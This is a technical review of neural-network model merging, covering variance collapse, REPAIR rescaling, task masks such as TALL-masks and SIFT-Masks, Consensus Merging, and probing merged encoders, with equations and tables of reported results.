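The easiest way to check whether the merged model can still grade harm would be a forced-choice test, which compares the probabilities it gives to the four labels and ignores what it writes. If the correct label usually ranked first, merging would have damaged the model's tendency to answer with a label but not its ability to grade harm. Choudhary and colleagues also did not train a probe to look for the harm level in the hidden states, where it could remain even if the label probabilities no longer reflected it.

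## Averaging independently trained networks: signals that fade layer by layer

The Gemma experiment did not show whether the merged model had lost the classifier's signal or still contained it in a form too weak to use. The evidence is clearer for image networks, in a harder kind of merge where the two networks share no base model. Researchers measured how strongly each merged layer responded to its input and found that the response faded with depth. Amplifying it restored much of the lost accuracy.

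### Identical functions, distant weights

Hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose a small network computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, then

$$W_2P^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PW_1x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x).$$

Reordering the rows of $W_1$ moves the units, and reordering the columns of $W_2$ to match cancels the effect.

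A small example network has two inputs and two hidden units. The first unit copies the first input, the second copies the second, and the output is 3 times the first unit minus 2 times the second. The input (1, 0) therefore gives 3, and (0, 1) gives −2. Swapping the hidden units gives a second network with the same outputs, but the cosine similarity between the two networks' weights is −0.8. Averaging the weights gives two identical hidden units that each add half of the first input to half of the second, so the merged network outputs 0.5 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though both original networks gave 3 and −2.

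Gong and Xu (2026) built a larger example while testing TwistedMerge, their procedure for checking whether several models can be aligned consistently. In each of several runs, they trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made four copies by reordering its hidden units. The copies from each run had identical accuracy, averaging 86.3% across runs, and their raw outputs differed by at most about 0.000003, which is rounding error.

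A similar ambiguity can affect specialists that do share a base model. Many developers fine-tune with a *LoRA adapter*, a small update trained on top of frozen base weights and stored as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $B$ with $BQ$ and $A$ with $Q^{-1}A$ leaves the product unchanged. Gong and Xu rewrote trained adapters this way, which left each adapter's own predictions unchanged. But when they averaged the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, the rewriting changed the merged model's predictions on up to 58% of the test inputs. Merging the products $BA$ instead avoided the problem.

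### Matching units and measuring the barrier

The usual remedy is to reorder one network's units before averaging. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, used a matching method that dates from 2015. It runs training data through both networks and finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of units in each layer with the highest total correlation:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i \mathrm{corr}\left(X^{(1)}_i,\ X^{(2)}_{\pi(i)}\right),$$

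where $X^{(1)}_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the first network. Other methods pair units by the similarity of their weights.

To judge the result, researchers compute the *loss barrier*, the largest rise in loss on the straight line between the two networks:

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big)-(1-\alpha)\mathcal L(\theta_1)-\alpha\mathcal L(\theta_2)\Big].$$

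Many papers also report barriers in accuracy. A barrier near zero means that every weighted average of the two networks does about as well as the originals. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task have almost no barrier between them if the neurons of one are reordered in the right way. Very wide, shallow networks fitted the conjecture, but the barrier rose sharply with depth.

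Bad matches are one possible cause. When Gong and Xu corrupted one of the matchings between their identical copies, the merged network lost up to 3.9 percentage points of accuracy. A method that forces all the matchings to agree (going from copy A to B to C must give the same pairing as going from A to C) removed the loss. But in 120 collections of models with no planted error, how much the matchings disagreed did not predict how much accuracy was lost in merging.

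### How averaging weakens a signal

Jordan and colleagues found a problem that remains even with the best available matching. Consider a matched pair of units in the first layer, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be their values before the activation function. Both networks receive the same input, so the averaged unit's value is exactly $(X_1+X_2)/2$. If both units have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

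$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2\rho\sigma^2}{4}=(0.5+0.5\rho)\,\sigma^2.$$

Units that learned the same feature have a correlation of $\rho=1$, so averaging them preserves all of the variance. In practice, matched units had a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging preserves about 70% of the variance, compared with 50% for uncorrelated units.

Losing 30% of the variance is harmless in one layer, but if every layer lost 30%, only $0.7^{10}\approx0.03$ of the original variance would remain after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues say this extension to deeper layers is an intuition rather than a rigorous argument. The formula is exact only in the first layer, because merging changes the inputs to later layers.

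To check this intuition, they added up the variance of all the units in each layer of the merged network and divided it by the average for the two original networks. In a merged 35-layer fully connected network, the ratio fell to nearly zero by the last layer. It fell more than tenfold in VGG, a convolutional image network trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, and in ResNet50, a deeper one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They call this *variance collapse*. A network whose last layers barely vary gives nearly the same answer for every image.

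A factor of 0.7 per layer would shrink the variance about 55-million-fold over fifty layers, which seems far too much for ResNet50, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The variance probably shrinks less in ResNets partly because their shortcut connections add a block's input to its output, which lets part of the signal skip the averaged weights.

Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, looked at what takes the place of the lost signal. They split a layer's output into a part that depends on the input and an offset that does not:

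$$f(x)=\underbrace{f(x)-f(0)}_{\text{depends on the input}}+\underbrace{f(0)}_{\text{offset}}.$$

In a merged eight-layer linear network, the input's contribution shrank towards zero while the offset grew until it dominated. The offset comes from the biases, constants that each layer adds to its output. If averaging scales every weight matrix by a factor $\lambda<1$, the input's contribution after $l$ layers is scaled by $\lambda^l$. A bias added at layer $j$ passes through only the remaining layers, so it is scaled by $\lambda^{l-j}$.

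Here the size of the weights does give some indication of the fading. Qu and Horvath found that the average weight size fell after merging, as expected when averaging vectors that point in different directions. Scaling the input-dependent part back up by the ratio of the old weight sizes to the new ones reduced the fading.

### Turning the signal back up

The correction from Jordan and colleagues, also called REPAIR, gives each unit or channel of the merged network the mean and spread that it had, on average, in the two originals. (A channel is a convolutional network's equivalent of a unit.) The exact version works as follows:

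1. Match the units of the two networks and average the weights.
2. Run training data through both original networks, recording the mean and standard deviation of each channel.
3. After each selected layer of the merged network, insert a normalization layer. This subtracts the channel's current mean and divides by its current standard deviation, then multiplies by the average of the two original standard deviations and adds the average of the two original means.
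4. Run about 5,000 training examples through the merged network so that the new layers can estimate its current means and standard deviations.
5. Freeze those estimates and fold the multiplications and shifts into the neighbouring weights, which restores the original architecture.

The table gives accuracy in percent for an equal mixture of two networks.

| Network and data | Originals | Matched and averaged | After rescaling |
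|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.6 | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50 at double width, ImageNet | 77.1 | below 1 | 64.2 |

Jordan and colleagues also describe the first result as a reduction in the barrier from 16% to 1.5%. The 16% is the best earlier result, which Singh and Jaggi obtained in 2020 with a more flexible matching method. The study's own merge was almost 30 points below the originals before rescaling, so the correction improved it by more than the drop from 16% to 1.5% suggests.

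The jump in ImageNet accuracy is good evidence that the merged weights still held usable features. Rescaling gives each channel one multiplier and one shift, the same for every image, so it cannot supply the information needed to tell classes apart. That information must already have been in the averaged weights, even though the uncorrected network scored below 1%. By the definitions used so far, much of the structure was present but not functioning, mostly because the signal was too weak.

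The type of normalization in the original network strongly affects how well the merged model works. Batch normalization uses fixed statistics once training ends, so it does not stop the signal from fading in a merged model. Layer normalization recomputes its statistics for every input. In wide ResNet20s on CIFAR-10, the merged model scored 32.3% with batch normalization and 90.3% with layer normalization before any correction. Rescaling raised these scores to 94.4% and 93.2%. Language models normalize each hidden state as they run, so fading alone is less likely to be the reason merged ones fail.

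### What rescaling leaves behind

ResNet50 remained 20 points short after the correction had restored its channels' variances, so weak signals were only part of the problem. The calculation for the first layer shows why. The correlation between the averaged unit and either original is

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2},\,X_1\right)=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}},$$

or about 0.84 when $\rho=0.4$. Multiplying the averaged unit by a constant makes it louder but leaves this correlation where it was. Only 70% of its variance follows the original unit, and the rest is, from that unit's point of view, noise from the other network. Later layers then have to work with a blend that neither network trained on. Better-matched features would help, and width may make them easier to find: doubling ResNet50's width cut the barrier from 20.1 to 12.9 points.

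Qu and Horvath tested where the damage arises by leaving some layers unmerged. They trained two VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, each with an accuracy of about 92%. Matching and averaging all 14 layers reduced accuracy to 46.5%. Running the first eight layers of both networks side by side and merging only the last six gave 91.2% without rescaling. Simple rescaling raised this to 92.4%, slightly better than either original, with 20% more parameters and 67% more computation. The last six layers hold about four-fifths of the weights, so averaging most of the weights barely reduced accuracy, and the share of weights averaged is evidently a poor predictor of the damage.

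In that experiment, REPAIR lowered the accuracy of the full merge from 46.5% to 39.1%, while multiplying the channels without resetting their means raised it to 84.7%. Qu and Horvath attribute this to an offset that REPAIR adds back, which can swamp a weak signal. This explanation is incomplete, because multiplication alone amplifies the merged network's own offset as much as its signal. The result is also hard to reconcile with Jordan and colleagues' finding that REPAIR left only small barriers in VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers. Differences in how the two teams trained their networks may explain the conflict. On ImageNet and in networks with shortcuts, Qu and Horvath still found REPAIR the most effective of the corrections they compared.

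Another approach is to keep the networks from drifting apart during training. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, trained several networks together and, every ten steps, moved each one 1% of the way towards the group's average. Averaging the networks at the end of training then worked well. In variants that averaged only every few epochs (passes through the data), REPAIR gave a small but consistent gain, while matching units gave none.

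### Fading in merges of fine-tuned models

In most of these experiments, both networks had learned the same task. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) merged specialists in different tasks, such as classifying satellite images, food and tissue samples. They pretrained two VGG16 networks separately on ImageNet, fine-tuned half of the specialists from each, and matched the units before merging. For comparison, they merged specialists that all came from one base model.

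Variance fell with depth in the merge from two base models, and REPAIR, which has to use one set of target statistics for every task, did not reliably help. In a merge of four tasks, REPAIR made the variance explode, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of tasks grew. The study's alternative, TACT, stores separate means and variances for each task and applies the relevant set when the model runs. The table gives the average percentage of the specialists' accuracy that plain weight averaging kept. The study reports REPAIR results only for merges from two base models.

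| Correction | Two bases, 4 tasks | Two bases, 12 tasks | One base, 4 tasks | One base, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 29.8 | 70.9 | 54.4 |
| REPAIR | 55.7 | 6.8 | – | – |
| TACT | 76.8 | 55.3 | 88.9 | 73.4 |

The gains under "one base" suggest that mismatched activations also hurt ordinary merges of fine-tuned models, but they don't prove that fading is the cause. TACT corrects means as well as variances, and it requires knowing which task each image belongs to, which is a considerable advantage. Retraining the final classifier on the merged features helped much less than TACT, so a rotation between encoder and classifier (covered in a later section) cannot account for most of the loss.

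Specialists fine-tuned from the same base model still averaged poorly when that model was weak. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned twelve specialists from each of two versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (an image model with the same basic design as a language model). A plain average kept 88.9% of the specialists' accuracy when the base model had been pretrained on 14 million images, but only 31.6% when it had been pretrained on 1.2 million. TACT left the lower figure essentially unchanged.

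*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) describes a related way for errors to build up. Some methods fit each layer's merged weights to reproduce the specialists' activations on inputs recorded from the original models. But in the merged model, the earlier layers have changed too, so later layers receive different inputs from the ones their weights were fitted to. This mismatch was larger in a larger vision transformer, and larger in the matrices that feed into attention than in those that carry its output onward.

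A fading signal could also escape the variance measurement entirely in a merge like the Gemma one. Let $X_0$ be a first-layer unit's value in the base model, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the changes due to each specialist's fine-tuning. The averaged unit has the value

$$X_0+\tfrac12D_1+\tfrac12D_2.$$

Averaging keeps the shared part at full strength and halves each specialist's part. When fine-tuning has moved the weights by less than one degree, as it had in Gemma, $X_0$ accounts for nearly all the variance, so the total variance would look normal however much the classifier's part had weakened. A useful test would have to measure the difference from the base model's activations.

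### Separately pretrained language models

Fine-tuned language models can merge well across languages. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that a merge of four models, fine-tuned for Italian, English, German and Dutch respectively, outscored each of them in its own language on ARC, a set of science questions. Dutch accuracy rose from 50% to 69%, and English gained 4%.

Models that share no pretraining are much harder to merge, partly because reordering neurons is not the only way to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. Every layer reads from and writes to the same hidden state, so one can rotate that state's coordinates throughout the network and adjust the weight matrices to compensate. The internal coordinates of each attention head can be changed in a similar way. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen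 (2026) first used such changes to make two models' weights as similar as possible. They then adjusted the rotations and other continuous changes in both models by gradient descent to lower the loss at random points on the line between them.

The table shows loss barriers for ViT-L, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet and for three sizes of the language model Pythia on Wikipedia text. For scale, guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9.

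| Alignment | ViT-L | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight similarity | 6.48 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned, both models | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Making the weights more similar barely helped, and it raised the barrier for the two larger Pythia models. The learned alignment removed about 90% of the barrier in ViT-L and 93 to 97% in the three Pythia models. It doesn't alter what either original model computes, because every change it makes to one set of weights is exactly offset elsewhere. Most of the damage from plain averaging therefore came from incompatible coordinates rather than from conflicts between what the models had learned.

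In the 160M Pythia model, the barrier rose from 0.18 to 0.37 when Li and Shen skipped aligning the matrices that determine what an attention head passes on. The barrier stayed the same when they skipped the matrices that determine where a head attends, though in a vision transformer aligning both kinds mattered.

These are pairs of general-purpose models with the same architecture and broadly the same job. A low barrier between them means that a merge keeps a skill both already have, which is easier than combining two different skills. The method also needs data and gradient descent, so it gives up some of the savings in data and compute that make merging attractive. It works better for some models than others. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization or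 the course of optimization may explain the difference.

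## Eight vision tasks stored in separate weights: nothing is overwritten, yet accuracy falls

All the merges described so far mixed different values at the same positions in the network, so one model's weights may have overwritten another's. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2024) ruled out overwriting by training eight image specialists that each changed a different set of weights. The merged model still lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary merge. The paper also found that a stored mask for each task restores nearly all the accuracy, and concluded that merging preserves the specialists' information. The first result is convincing, but the conclusion goes too far because the masks may supply much of what they appear to recover.

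### An eighth of the weights for each task

Wang and colleagues wanted to distinguish two explanations for the accuracy lost in merging. *Information erasure* means adding the task vectors destroys part of what they contained, for example when two tasks change a weight in opposite directions. *Task interference* means each task's changes remain, but the other tasks' changes stop them from working properly.

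The researchers used CLIP and the eight tasks from Ilharco and colleagues' early merging experiments, which include classifying satellite photos, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They divided the weights at random into eight equal sets and updated only one set, different each time, when training each specialist. Every change in the sum of the eight task vectors therefore comes from a single specialist. The table gives average results in percent.

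| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' accuracy | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| Accuracy after task arithmetic | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Share of specialists' accuracy kept | 77.0 | 76.6 |

The base model already scores 48.4% on these tasks, so both merges kept only about half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

In task arithmetic, a scaling constant below 1 weakens every update even if none of them overlap. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues tried constants from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose the one that did best on validation data. If they did the same here, they also tested full-strength updates, which did no better.

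The near-tie between 77.0% and 76.6% is harder to interpret. It suggests that overlap does little harm, but when only an eighth of a specialist's weights can be trained, each of those weights may have to change more. Larger changes would disturb the other tasks more and could cancel the benefit of keeping the updates separate. The paper does not report the size of the updates. The experiment does show that a large loss can occur without overlap.

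### How an intact update can fail

A network with one weight in each of two layers shows how this can happen. Its output is $w_2w_1x$, and both weights are 1 in the base model. Task A changes $w_2$ to 2, and task B changes $w_1$ to −1. The two task vectors are perpendicular and have no sign conflict. The merged network contains both changes at full strength.

For the input 1, task A's specialist outputs 2, but the merged network outputs −2. Task A's weight is exactly as training left it, but task B has reversed the sign of its input. Task B's specialist outputs −1, so the merged output has the right sign for task B but is twice as large. Task B's weight is also unchanged, but the layer that receives its output has changed. The two changes multiply each other, and a later section covers an attempt to measure and remove that interaction.

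For merging to work, each update should affect the output only on its own task's inputs. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that this property is usually called *weight disentanglement*. The property concerns what the network computes, and storing the updates in separate weights does not guarantee it.

In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test, but they started with ordinary specialists and searched for the 1% of weights whose changes mattered most to each task. Adding only those changes to the base model recovered about 99% of a specialist's performance. For most pairs of the language tasks they examined, the overlap between the two selected sets was less than 5% of their combined weights. Yet merging the small updates for the eight vision tasks gave an accuracy of only 79.9%. That is much better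 than the 70.1% they measured for task arithmetic, so small updates help, but it is still about ten points below the specialists' 90.5%.

They also found that merges of two conflicting language tasks got worse as the overlap grew. But larger sets of weights increase both the overlap and the number of changes, so this comparison can't show which one made the merges worse.

### Recovering the accuracy with masks

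In the experiment with separate weights, one can restore any specialist by switching off the seven-eighths of the changes that belong to other tasks. Wang and colleagues extended this idea to ordinary specialists, whose changes overlap. Their method, *TALL-masks*, gives each task a list of ones and zeros that covers every weight (the masks in the Gemma study covered whole attention heads). Let $\tau_{\text{sum}}$ be the sum of all the task vectors. The aim is to find the mask that brings this sum closest to the task's own vector:

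$$m_t^*=\arg\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^P}\ \|m\odot\tau_{\text{sum}}-\tau_t\|_1,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Each weight contributes separately to this total. Keeping the merged change leaves an error of $|\tau_{\text{sum}}-\tau_t|$ at that weight, and dropping it leaves an error of $|\tau_t|$. The best mask therefore keeps the change when the first error is no larger than the second. The researchers added an adjustable factor:

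$$m_t=1\quad\text{where}\quad|\tau_t|\ \ge\ \lambda_t\,|\tau_{\text{sum}}-\tau_t|.$$

A smaller $\lambda_t$ keeps more weights. Its value for each task was chosen by validation accuracy from five values between 0.2 and 0.6. All five are below 1, so the masks keep more weights than they would based on distance alone.

Suppose again that three specialists change a weight by 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, which sum to 0.2. With $\lambda=0.6$, only the first specialist's mask keeps this merged change, so its task gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.4$, the second specialist's mask keeps it too, although that specialist changed the weight in the opposite direction. A mask can only keep the merged change or set it to zero, so it seldom restores a specialist's original change.

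Even so, the recovery is impressive. The table shows average accuracy in percent for two sizes of CLIP and for T5-large, a language model.

| Model and tasks | Base model | Task arithmetic | With masks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 48.4 | 70.8 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 56.1 | 60.6 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 65.1 | 74.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
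| T5-large, 11 tasks | 36.9 | 63.6 | 76.5 | 78.7 |

With 20 tasks, the merged version of the smaller CLIP model is barely better than the base model, yet the masks recover 99.2% of the specialists' accuracy. The figure for T5-large is lower, at 96.2%. Storing the base model, the summed vector and 20 masks takes 8.2 gigabits, compared with 57 for the 20 specialists of the smaller CLIP model.

### How much of the skill is in the mask?

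Wang and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that merging erased none of the information in the specialists. This can't be strictly true for ordinary fine-tuning, because many different sets of task vectors have the same sum. Even with separate weights, the sum contains every trained value but doesn't show which task each value belongs to. Building a mask requires both the original task vector and validation examples from the task.

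A mask can also hold a lot of information, since it has one bit per weight, or about 88 million bits per task for the smaller CLIP model. *BitDelta* (2024) describes a compression method that uses nearly the same number of bits to store the direction of each weight's change and a few scaling factors. This kept most of a fine-tuned language model's performance. A refined version in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) scored slightly above the uncompressed models in all three of its comparisons.

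A mask can even create a skill in an untrained network. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a well-chosen mask over random weights matched the performance of a fully trained network. But finding that mask took a long search, whereas TALL-masks follow a fixed rule with one adjustable number per task.

*Less is More* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer comparison. Its method, T-Switch, replaces the merged vector with a vector of ones, so all the information about a task is in its stored key. The key records which weights to change, the direction of each change and a single scale for all of them. On the eight vision tasks, T-Switch scored 90.98%, compared with 91.01% for the specialists.

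TALL-masks do not store directions, so these must come from the merged vector. But a vector of random numbers might do nearly as well, so this may not be good evidence that the merged vector preserved something. With $\lambda=1$, the rule keeps an entry only if it has the same sign as the specialist's change and is at most twice as large. About half of the random entries would have the right sign by chance. If their sizes were suitable, the mask could keep correct directions for up to half of the weights and drop the rest. DARE often drops an even larger share of the changes with little harm, as long as it scales up the ones it keeps.

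Wang and colleagues do not report testing their masks on a vector of random numbers, or on a merged vector that leaves out the task in question. If masks also recovered 99% of the accuracy from those vectors, recovery from the full merge would not be evidence of preservation. Their comparison with simpler masks shows that recovery depends on how the mask is chosen. On 20 tasks, masks that kept the largest 10% of changes recovered only 82.1% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 99.2% for TALL-masks.

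So the merged model can't necessarily use information that someone could recover with a key. Without a mask, the network applies all of its changes to every image, and its accuracy is the 70.8% in the table. Masks also seem to help only on the tasks they belong to. *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient* (2025) reports that TALL-masks beat TIES by 92.3% to 88.1% on six merged tasks but only by 69.5% to 69.2% on two others.

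Choosing the right mask for each input is less of an obstacle. Qi and colleagues built a version of T-Switch that compares each image with a few stored examples to identify its task. Average accuracy fell only from 90.98% to 90.25%, mostly because two tasks use similar pictures of scenes. The other tasks were easy to tell apart, which might not be true of requests to a language model.

Later papers describe the original finding differently. *Model Merging* presents it as support for the view that interference hides task information. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) states that the information "provably survives", which is too strong for anything beyond the experiment with separate weights. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work but describes the damage as information erasure.

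### Hundreds of tasks

With many more tasks, TALL-masks recover much less. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) wanted to merge hundreds of specialists so that subtracting any one of them later would remove its training data. One test used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, with one specialist per author.

Their own method, SIFT-Masks, changes the fine-tuning. Before training, it assigns each weight a random direction, the same for all specialists, and a specialist may move the weight only in that direction or leave it unchanged. Each task's mask marks the weights that its specialist moved. The table compares each final model with the specialist it is meant to reproduce. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, in thousands, and the last column is the average probability the model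 assigns to the correct answer.

| Method | Distance | Sign conflicts | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 606 | 587 million | 0.09 |
| TALL-masks | 549 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, with stored masks | 203 | 95 million | 0.24 |
| SIFT-Masks | 223 | 0 | 0.94 |

Neither sign conflicts nor weight distance predicts the answer probabilities. TALL-masks and SIFT-Masks both have no sign conflicts, but their answer probabilities are 0.31 and 0.94. Localize-and-Stitch has the smallest weight distance to its specialists, yet it does worse than TALL-masks, whose rule is designed to minimise that distance. Kuo and colleagues point out that the conflict count ignores zeros, so deleting weight changes at random would lower it.

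The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TALL-masks. Kuo and colleagues averaged the task vectors, whereas the original method adds them, and averaging 200 vectors with mixed signs leaves very small changes. They scaled up the masked model's changes by a factor of at most 1.6, which may have been far too little. Averaging shrinks the changes less in SIFT-Masks because all its specialists move a given weight in the same direction. Repeating the comparison with a wider range of scales would show whether TALL-masks lost accuracy because its changes were too small.

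The gap was smaller in a test with 2,500 Reddit users, where each specialist learned to match one user's comments to the right forum. The separate specialists scored 86%, plain averaging 59%, TALL-masks 73% and SIFT-Masks 82%.

### Selfish and catastrophic weights

Masks can also improve a single merged model that runs without them. Wang and colleagues counted how many task masks keep each weight. They call a weight *selfish* if exactly one mask keeps it and *catastrophic* if none does. Their method, Consensus Merging, resets both kinds to the base model's values. The table shows average accuracy in percent, starting from task arithmetic.

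| Model and tasks | Nothing removed | Catastrophic removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 70.8 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 60.6 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 74.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| T5-large with (IA)³, 11 tasks | 59.7 | 60.8 | 55.7 |

Most of the gain on images comes from removing catastrophic weights. Also removing selfish weights adds about a point for CLIP but lowers the score by five points in the last row, where the specialists used (IA)³, which trains only a small number of scaling values. Removing selfish weights also slightly worsened merges made with TIES on the smaller CLIP model.

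The names "catastrophic" and "selfish" are misleading. If eight tasks all change a weight by 0.1, the sum is 0.8, too far from 0.1 for any task's mask to keep the weight at any of the tested $\lambda$ values. The weight then counts as catastrophic even though all eight tasks change it by the same amount, and the problem is that the sum overshoots. A skill may also depend on selfish weights. In the experiment with separate weights, every changed weight belongs to one task, so removing selfish weights would leave only the base model.

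Results from other teams are mixed. He and colleagues confirmed a gain on the eight vision tasks, from 70.1% to 73.7%, but found none when they merged three versions of the language model GPT2-XL. In Im and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, the method raised the retained share of the specialists' performance from 71% to 94%. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) reports that the method lagged substantially when merging agents for retrieval-based question answering. *CALM* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that weights chosen because they help one task may stop helping after the merge, so its method tests each mask against all the tasks.

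Single merged networks have since closed much of the accuracy gap on the original eight vision tasks by other means. *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim* (Du and Lin, 2026) lists 65.8% for plain averaging and 85.2% for WUDI-Merging, compared with 90.5% for the specialists. TALL-masks combined with TIES reach 88.7% but take 2.25 times the storage of one model. TSV-C, which stores a compressed version of each task vector and no merged vector, reaches 89.5% with 2.08 times the storage.

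## Information that can be read from a merged model but does not reach its answers

The masks in the previous section recovered accuracy by switching off parts of the merged network. Other researchers left the network unchanged and examined its hidden states. In merged classifiers, these often held enough information for a correct answer even when the model answered incorrectly. The evidence for language models is weaker because it shows what information a probe can read, but not whether the model uses it.

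### Old heads on a merged encoder

A classifier consists of an *encoder*, which turns an input into a hidden state, and a *head*, which holds one weight vector for each class. The head scores each class by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that class's vector, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Different tasks have different classes, so people usually merge only the encoders and keep each specialist's head unchanged. Each head then receives hidden states from a merged encoder that it was not trained with.

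In *Fine-tuning Aligned Classifiers for Merging Outputs*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether this mismatch explains the low scores of merged classifiers. They merged five specialists built on BERT, an early language model from Google, each of which sorts texts such as news stories or product reviews into 4 to 14 classes. In plots of the merged model's hidden states, the classes still formed separate clusters, but in different places from the specialists' clusters. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so they are only suggestive.

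A nearest-neighbour test gives better evidence. It ignores the old head:

1. Choose $k$ labelled examples of each class at random and run them through the merged encoder.
2. Run the test text through the same encoder.
3. Measure the average distance from the test text's hidden state to the $k$ examples of each class, and pick the class with the smallest average.

Kong and colleagues also trained a new head for each task on a few unlabelled texts, using the specialist's predictions as targets. The table gives average accuracy in percent with $k=5$.

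| Encoder | Old head | Nearest neighbours | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Plain average | 55.8 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 64.3 | 69.5 | 71.8 |
| TIES | 65.1 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| Specialists | 76.3 | – | – |

The largest gain was on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. The plain average scored 55.1% with the old head and 91.5% by nearest neighbours, using only 70 labelled examples. The labels alone can't explain this gain, because the base model stays close to guessing with the same examples. Something from fine-tuning therefore survived in the merged encoder. The base-model comparison is still worth repeating with many more labels, since a well-trained head might extract more from the base model than five examples per class allow.

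The choice of head also affects comparisons between merging methods. Plain averaging trails task arithmetic by 8.5 points with the old heads but by only 2.6 with new ones. Much of the apparent difference in quality therefore came from how well each merge suited the old heads.

The nearest-neighbour test did not always beat the old head. For the plain average, accuracy on Yelp reviews was 42.1% with the test and 49.8% with the old head, and on Amazon reviews it was 41.2% and 45.0%. On T5-large, a bigger language model, the test did worse on average than the old heads for all three merging methods, even with 20 examples per class. The information can still be present when the test scores low, because the test gives every dimension of the hidden state equal weight, while a head can learn to ignore the unhelpful ones. A new head raised the accuracy of the plain average of the T5-large models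 from 64.5% to 75.3%, compared with 80.9% for the specialists.

The labelled examples also have to pass through the merged encoder, so they must be kept. Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, study the case where old data is unavailable and each new specialist is added to a running merge. They classify images by the nearest class average, and after each merge adjust the model to bring its hidden states back towards those of the previous version.

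### A rotation that changes no distance

A head can fail even when the hidden states have lost no information. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, and the head answers "cat" when the first is larger and "dog" when the second is larger. Merging then rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$.

| Animal | Specialist's hidden state | Answer | Merged hidden state | Answer | Length of both |
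|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | cat | (−1, 3) | dog | 3.16 |
| Cat | (4, 1) | cat | (−1, 4) | dog | 4.12 |
| Dog | (1, 3) | dog | (−3, 1) | dog | 3.16 |
| Dog | (1, 4) | dog | (−4, 1) | dog | 4.12 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as for a head that always outputs "dog". Yet all lengths and the distances between points are unchanged. The two cats are still 1 apart, and the closest cat and dog are still 2.83 apart. Given one labelled cat and one labelled dog, the nearest-neighbour test would classify the other two animals correctly.

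Rotating the head's weights by the same 90 degrees fixes the problem. The score for "cat" becomes the second number, and the score for "dog" becomes the first number with its sign reversed. The rescaling used to repair faded networks would not help by itself, because multiplying the two numbers by positive factors leaves the cats' first number negative and their second positive. The head would still output "dog".

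### How much of the loss is a rotation?

Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, and merging could do more to them than rotate them. Kong and colleagues fitted corrections of the form

$$G(x)=Ax+b,$$

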